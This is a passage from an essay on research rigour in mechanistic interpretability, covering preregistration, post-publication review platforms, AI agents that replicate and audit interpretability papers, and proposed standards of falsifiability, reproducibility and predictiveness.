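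McCann acknowledges that these three passes are only checks of the machinery. The fourth test, which compares the network's outputs with the correct algorithm's, could fail and did, with an error 1.74 times the threshold. The intervention tests could also fail when applied across separately trained networks, and they did, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69. This failure led to the paper's main hypothesis, that such networks carry out the same computation in rotated coordinates.

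### Who checks the record

Richards keeps the plan, its one revision and the data in a public repository with a full version history, so anyone can compare the plan with the analysis. But Richards controls the repository, so an independent registry would establish the plan's date more reliably, though it couldn't show that the researcher hadn't already run the experiment.

Writing a preregistration plan after running the experiment is a bigger problem in interpretability than in psychology. A psychologist may need months to recruit participants, whereas someone with a public model can run an experiment in an afternoon and then write the plan. Registered reports don't prevent this either. A better safeguard would be to have somebody else hold the test data, as in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, whose organisers keep a private test set.

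Researchers can't preregister a discovery they haven't made, which is the usual objection to preregistration, but they can preregister tests of claims they go on to present as established. Nobody at *Distill* could have planned to find high–low frequency detectors. Once the *Distill* researchers suspected that a neuron detected curves, however, they could have registered how it should respond to drawings of angles. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their framework because its purpose is to produce hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues' division of families into two sets shows how one project can include both exploratory work and tests of claims.

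### Review and replication

Many problems emerge only after publication. The two papers that disagreed over how small networks multiply permutations had both passed peer review before a third study partly reconciled them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue for continuous reviewing. Researchers already post failed replications, small corrections and criticisms, but these posts are scattered across forums, social media and Discord servers, where others may never find them.

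Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform for this material. Users could comment on a result at any time, attach their own experiments, and trace which assumptions and earlier claims a conclusion depends on. Advice that proved useful would gradually become guidelines for auditors. Their first examples are familiar practices, such as testing a method on random models, reporting cases where it fails, and following up a probe with an intervention. They cite precedents from other fields, including the MIAME rules for reporting gene-expression experiments and the GRADE system for rating medical evidence.

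The proposed platform would need many volunteers, and checking someone else's circuit takes time and usually earns less credit than publishing a new one. Lan and colleagues recognise that the platform would be much less useful without active participation and call for a community effort, but this call does little by itself to solve the problem. They also mention Second Look Research, which takes the more direct approach of producing open-source replications of work in mechanistic interpretability and AI safety.

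AI agents could do some of the checking. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built a system on Claude Code that reads a paper, runs its code and tries to repeat its results. It also tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model. One of its checks compares the research plan with the code, to catch researchers who quietly replace the planned method with one that gives better results. A similar agent could also compare a preregistration with the analysis that followed.

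They tested it on 30 pieces of mechanistic interpretability research, ten by people and twenty by AI agents. Human evaluators used the same checklists and took an average of 2.2 hours per piece.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement between system and humans | Over 80% |
| Agreement when the system couldn't run code | About 45% |
| Problems found by humans | 87 |
| Of these, also found by the system | 67 |
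| Further problems found only by the system | 51 |

If all 51 extra problems are real, there were 138 in total, of which the system found 86% and the humans 63%. But the comparison favours the system, which ran three times on each piece and recorded a failure if any run found one, while only one person evaluated each piece. The three evaluators also helped write the paper, and they were the ones who rated the system's judgements highly. An outside panel would need to check the 51 problems before anyone could conclude that the system is more thorough than people.

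The low score without running code is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on counting extra problems. In one case, an AI-written report gave a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit, but repeating the experiment gave 0.72. The original agent had used only some of the examples. More than 90% of the 30 pieces had at least one reproducibility problem, but this is weak evidence about published papers, because AI agents produced two thirds of the sample.

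Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, gave agents the harder task of designing their own experiments. For each of 16 recent papers, an agent received only the main claim, without access to the paper or its code. Human experts gave Mechanist, the group's own system, 87% for its use of data, 83% for experimental design, 92% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. It scored higher than plain Claude Code on all four.

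These percentages measure how carefully the agent worked, not how many of the 16 claims held up. The design could still become a demanding test of a claim. If an agent reaches the same conclusion by a different method, the conclusion probably doesn't depend on the original settings. If it fails, either the claim or the agent's experiment may be wrong. The scoring also gave credit for using the method that a claim called for, and Wang and colleagues fault Claude Code for once substituting a different steering technique. That makes sense for judging an agent, but it would rule out some of the most informative replications.

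### Standards for claims and their enforcement

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They illustrate the need for all three with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron controls the masculine ending. The neuron may respond to doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or to men, in which case the model need not be biased.

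Both interpretations are falsifiable, and both will pass every test on similar data. To decide between them, a researcher has to test cases where their predictions differ, such as sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs.

Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
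| Concept bottleneck models, which must predict by way of concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the methods meets all three requirements. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and they apply to whole methods, although the requirements concern claims. A claim about attention can be falsifiable, as Jain and Wallace showed by testing one. Reproducibility also guarantees little. Probes are rated "yes" for it, but a probe can reliably read sentiment from an untrained network.

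Others had asked for similar changes. According to Lan and colleagues, Lee Sharkey and colleagues warned in their 2025 review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that studies leave a lot of room for subjective interpretation unless they test their hypotheses extensively. Without such tests, researchers have no objective way to choose between competing explanations.

Researchers agree on principles, but Lan and colleagues write that the field still lacks a widely accepted and consistently enforced approach. Authors at leading machine learning conferences answer general checklists, which Bai and colleagues note cover statistical significance and the reproducibility of the main results. Bugaud offers a more specific checklist for papers that make mechanistic claims.

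A checklist would be easy for a conference to adopt, but Lan and colleagues caution that passing one can give a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should rely on an auditing system before researchers have tested it in practice. For example, a reviewer who only counted passes on McCann's four thresholds would have recorded three, and missed the explanation that none of those three could have failed.
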